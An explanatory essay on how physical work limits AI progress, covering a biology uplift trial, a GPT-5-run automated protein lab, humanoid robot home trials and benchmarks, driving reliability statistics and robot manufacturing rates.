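But manual skill can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 69% of the group with AI and 55% of the group without it succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. In another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have noticed these mistakes, but beginners who need the advice are less able to judge it.

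Newer models would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a beginner would still have to carry out the correct instructions by hand. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Models have improved a lot since then, and people have had more practice with them. But mid-2025 models already did very well on written biology tests, and forecasters had predicted a 27% success rate with AI, about five times the actual rate. Measuring how much a 2026 model would help a beginner would therefore take another trial, since neither this one nor newer test scores can settle it.

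### A laboratory that machines run

Another approach is to replace the beginner's hands with machines. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and had it look for a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop with four steps:

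1. GPT-5 designs a batch of mixtures to test.
2. A program rejects any design that the machines could not carry out.
3. Ginkgo's software turns the remaining designs into instructions, and the machines make the mixtures and measure how much protein each one produces.
4. GPT-5 analyses the measurements and designs the next batch.

The loop ran six times in six months and tested 29,527 mixtures, or about 36,000 including the project's other tests. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and the best mixture also produced 27% more protein.

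People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols for the machines, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested. They also improved two of the most important ingredients halfway through. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes.

It is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then GPT-5 had received internet access, better data and the paper describing the previous record, and the staff had improved their ingredients. The $698 figure comes from that paper rather than from a new test at Ginkgo, so differences between the two laboratories could account for some of the 40%.

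Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had a fundamental design flaw. In one, a unit conversion error left every mixture without most of its ingredients. The error rate was low partly because the checking program rejected faulty designs. To allow for these rejections, GPT-5 had to produce about twice as many designs as the laboratory needed.

OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that it has shown the improvement for only one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced enough of six of them to see in a standard test.

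GPT-5 did not need the manual skills that the beginners lacked, because Ginkgo's engineers had already built machines that reliably performed a limited set of operations. This approach suits running thousands of similar experiments, but it would be much less useful for a one-off experiment that needs new equipment.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Robots also do well when the work and the surroundings stay the same. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, about five million industrial robots were operating worldwide in 2025. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, a humanoid robot made by the company Figure moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, about one every 50 seconds. BMW installed extra safety barriers around it.

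Home layouts vary, so in September 2026 Figure tested whether a robot running its Helix 2.5 model could make beds, fold towels and put away toys in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to finish the whole task within a time limit, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. The robot had learned the three tasks elsewhere with different objects, so the test measured whether those skills carried over to new homes and did not cover chores it hadn't been taught.

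The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行* gives success rates of 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys. These are the company's own figures, and according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, they have not been independently peer reviewed.

The 40% success rate for toys is better than it looks, because the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys without missing one. If success on each toy were independent of the others, a 94% success rate per toy would give about 40% for 14 toys (0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.42). For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, the rate per toy would have to reach about 99.6%, which means failing about one-seventeenth as often on each toy.

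The last, most precise part of a task seems to be especially hard. *X2Real* (2026) tested four general-purpose robot models on simulated tabletop tasks, in familiar conditions and in conditions outside their training. One model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% in the unfamiliar conditions. Another completed fewer than 5% of tasks even in familiar conditions, but scored 34 out of 100 for partial progress. The models could often work out what to do and complete the early steps, but had trouble finishing. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a new camera angle or starting position usually disrupted such models more than new lighting or a new background.

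Some robot skills carry over more widely. Ai, Amin and colleagues report in *π0.7* that a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence folded a T-shirt using a type of robot on which it had not been trained to do laundry. It did about as well as expert human operators controlling that robot on their first attempts. This is also a company's account of its own model, but switching to a new type of robot is a harder test of transfer than doing a known task in a new house.

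Language models can also control robots by writing code. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 25 November 2026) tested nine models, each controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model could practise each task five times and keep its notes and code before facing ten new scenes with different rooms and task details.

In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its destination without disturbing any packages, and Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke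 it at least once.

An average over such different tasks depends heavily on which ones the designers include. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly led another benchmark, RoboDojo, because it excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It struggled with precise movements, which specialised robot models handled better, so a few more precision tasks could have put another model first.

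### Driving and rare events

Driving systems have been tested far more than housework robots, and they show how long it can take to remove the last failures. Their reliability can be measured by how long a car drives on average before it fails, rather than by timing separate tasks. Using data up to mid-2025, METR estimated that this figure for Tesla's driving system was doubling only about once every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 14 months at the 131-day doubling time METR measured on its software tasks.

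Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a two-minute horizon for making coffee. That horizon would have to double about five times to reach an hour of similar work, which would take less than two years at the pace of software but more than eight at the pace of Tesla's system. A single measurement isn't enough to tell which pace is closer to that of household robots.

One reason for slow progress is that serious failures become harder to study as they become rarer. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars have a serious crash less than once in 10 million miles. If they crashed exactly that often, the chance of driving n million miles without a crash would be

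p = e^(−n/10)

This falls to 5% when n is about 30, so the company would need about 30 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident. A hundred cars each driving 200 miles a day would take just over four years to cover that distance. A thousand cars would take five months, but a major change to the software could make much of the earlier driving irrelevant. A company can also learn from near misses and simulations, but only if they resemble the crashes that would happen on the road.

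Robotaxi companies can operate before their cars can handle every situation alone. They can limit the service to areas they have tested and have staff advise cars remotely when they get stuck. If each car needed two minutes of help every five hours, one person could in theory look after 150 cars, though a company would need spare staff for events such as a power cut, when many cars might need help at once. Remote advice can't help in a sudden emergency, so the car must still be able to brake or stop safely by itself.

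Home robots may arrive in a similar way. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 robot whose owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated chores. This lets 1X sell the robot before it is fully reliable, but a stranger may see inside the owner's home. The arrangement saves much labour only if the robot rarely needs help, because supervising a whole chore just moves the work elsewhere.

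### Physical limits on research and growth

Clumsy robots do little to slow AI research directly, because an agent can write code, train a model and analyse the results without doing any physical work. But the research runs on chips in data centres, and people have to make the chips, build the data centres and supply them with power. A laboratory can speed up its research for a while by using its existing computers better. If further progress needs much more computing, even a laboratory with very fast agents will have to wait for more chips and data centres to be built.

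In the wider economy, physical work such as laying bricks, cooking meals and lifting patients is part of the product. If half of an economy's working time were physical and AI made all the other work instant, the bottleneck formula would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of two. Even that assumes physical work could keep up with the extra demand.

Some people expect this limit to disappear soon after AI research is automated, as it does in the AI 2027 scenario. They think poor software is the main thing holding robots back, and that automated researchers could improve it quickly. Figure's results offer some support, because better training alone made a large difference. The company trained two models on the same data for the three chores, one from scratch and one that had first learned from a huge collection of videos of human behaviour. The first succeeded in about 9% of trials and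 the second in 56%.

An experiment by a group called Robocurve is more direct evidence, because AI helped make the improvement. Two robot arms controlled by GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, they succeeded in five of ten attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools built with OpenAI's Codex that let Astra send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed. The arms succeeded in all ten attempts, and the median time fell to four minutes. This was a small test of one simple task, but the gain required no new robot or model.

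The main reply is that robots need physical data and physical testing, both of which take time. Language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable store of robot behaviour exists, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Figure is building a substitute from videos that people make of their everyday activities. More than 86,000 people contribute each week, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, so a company with enough money can gather some kinds of data quickly. But video doesn't record how hard a hand grips a glass, so it can't replace all practice with a real robot.

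Testing is harder to speed up. Understanding Robots reports that one company's walking robot coped with almost every floor but not with an unusually rough carpet. Another company simulated a warehouse in which workers always went to the nearest robot. Real workers did not always do this, and the company's software performed very differently with them. Some of a third company's older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had slowly bent out of place. An automated researcher might have fixed each problem within hours of learning about it, but finding the problems required running the robots in real conditions, in one case long enough for a chip to bend.

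Faster research would still greatly shorten development. Suppose a reliable household robot would take six years to develop, four for research and two for physical testing. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall to 2.4 years, most of it testing. Companies could reduce the testing time by running more robots at once, but they would have to build those robots first.

Manufacturing would also limit how quickly robots changed the economy. Businesses now install just over 600,000 industrial robots a year, 11% more than the year before. If humanoid production started at that level and grew at the same rate, building the first 100 million would take about 28 years. If production doubled every year, it would take between seven and eight years. Robots that could help build more robots might make such rapid growth possible, but they would first have to be reliable enough for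 factory work that today's robots can't do.
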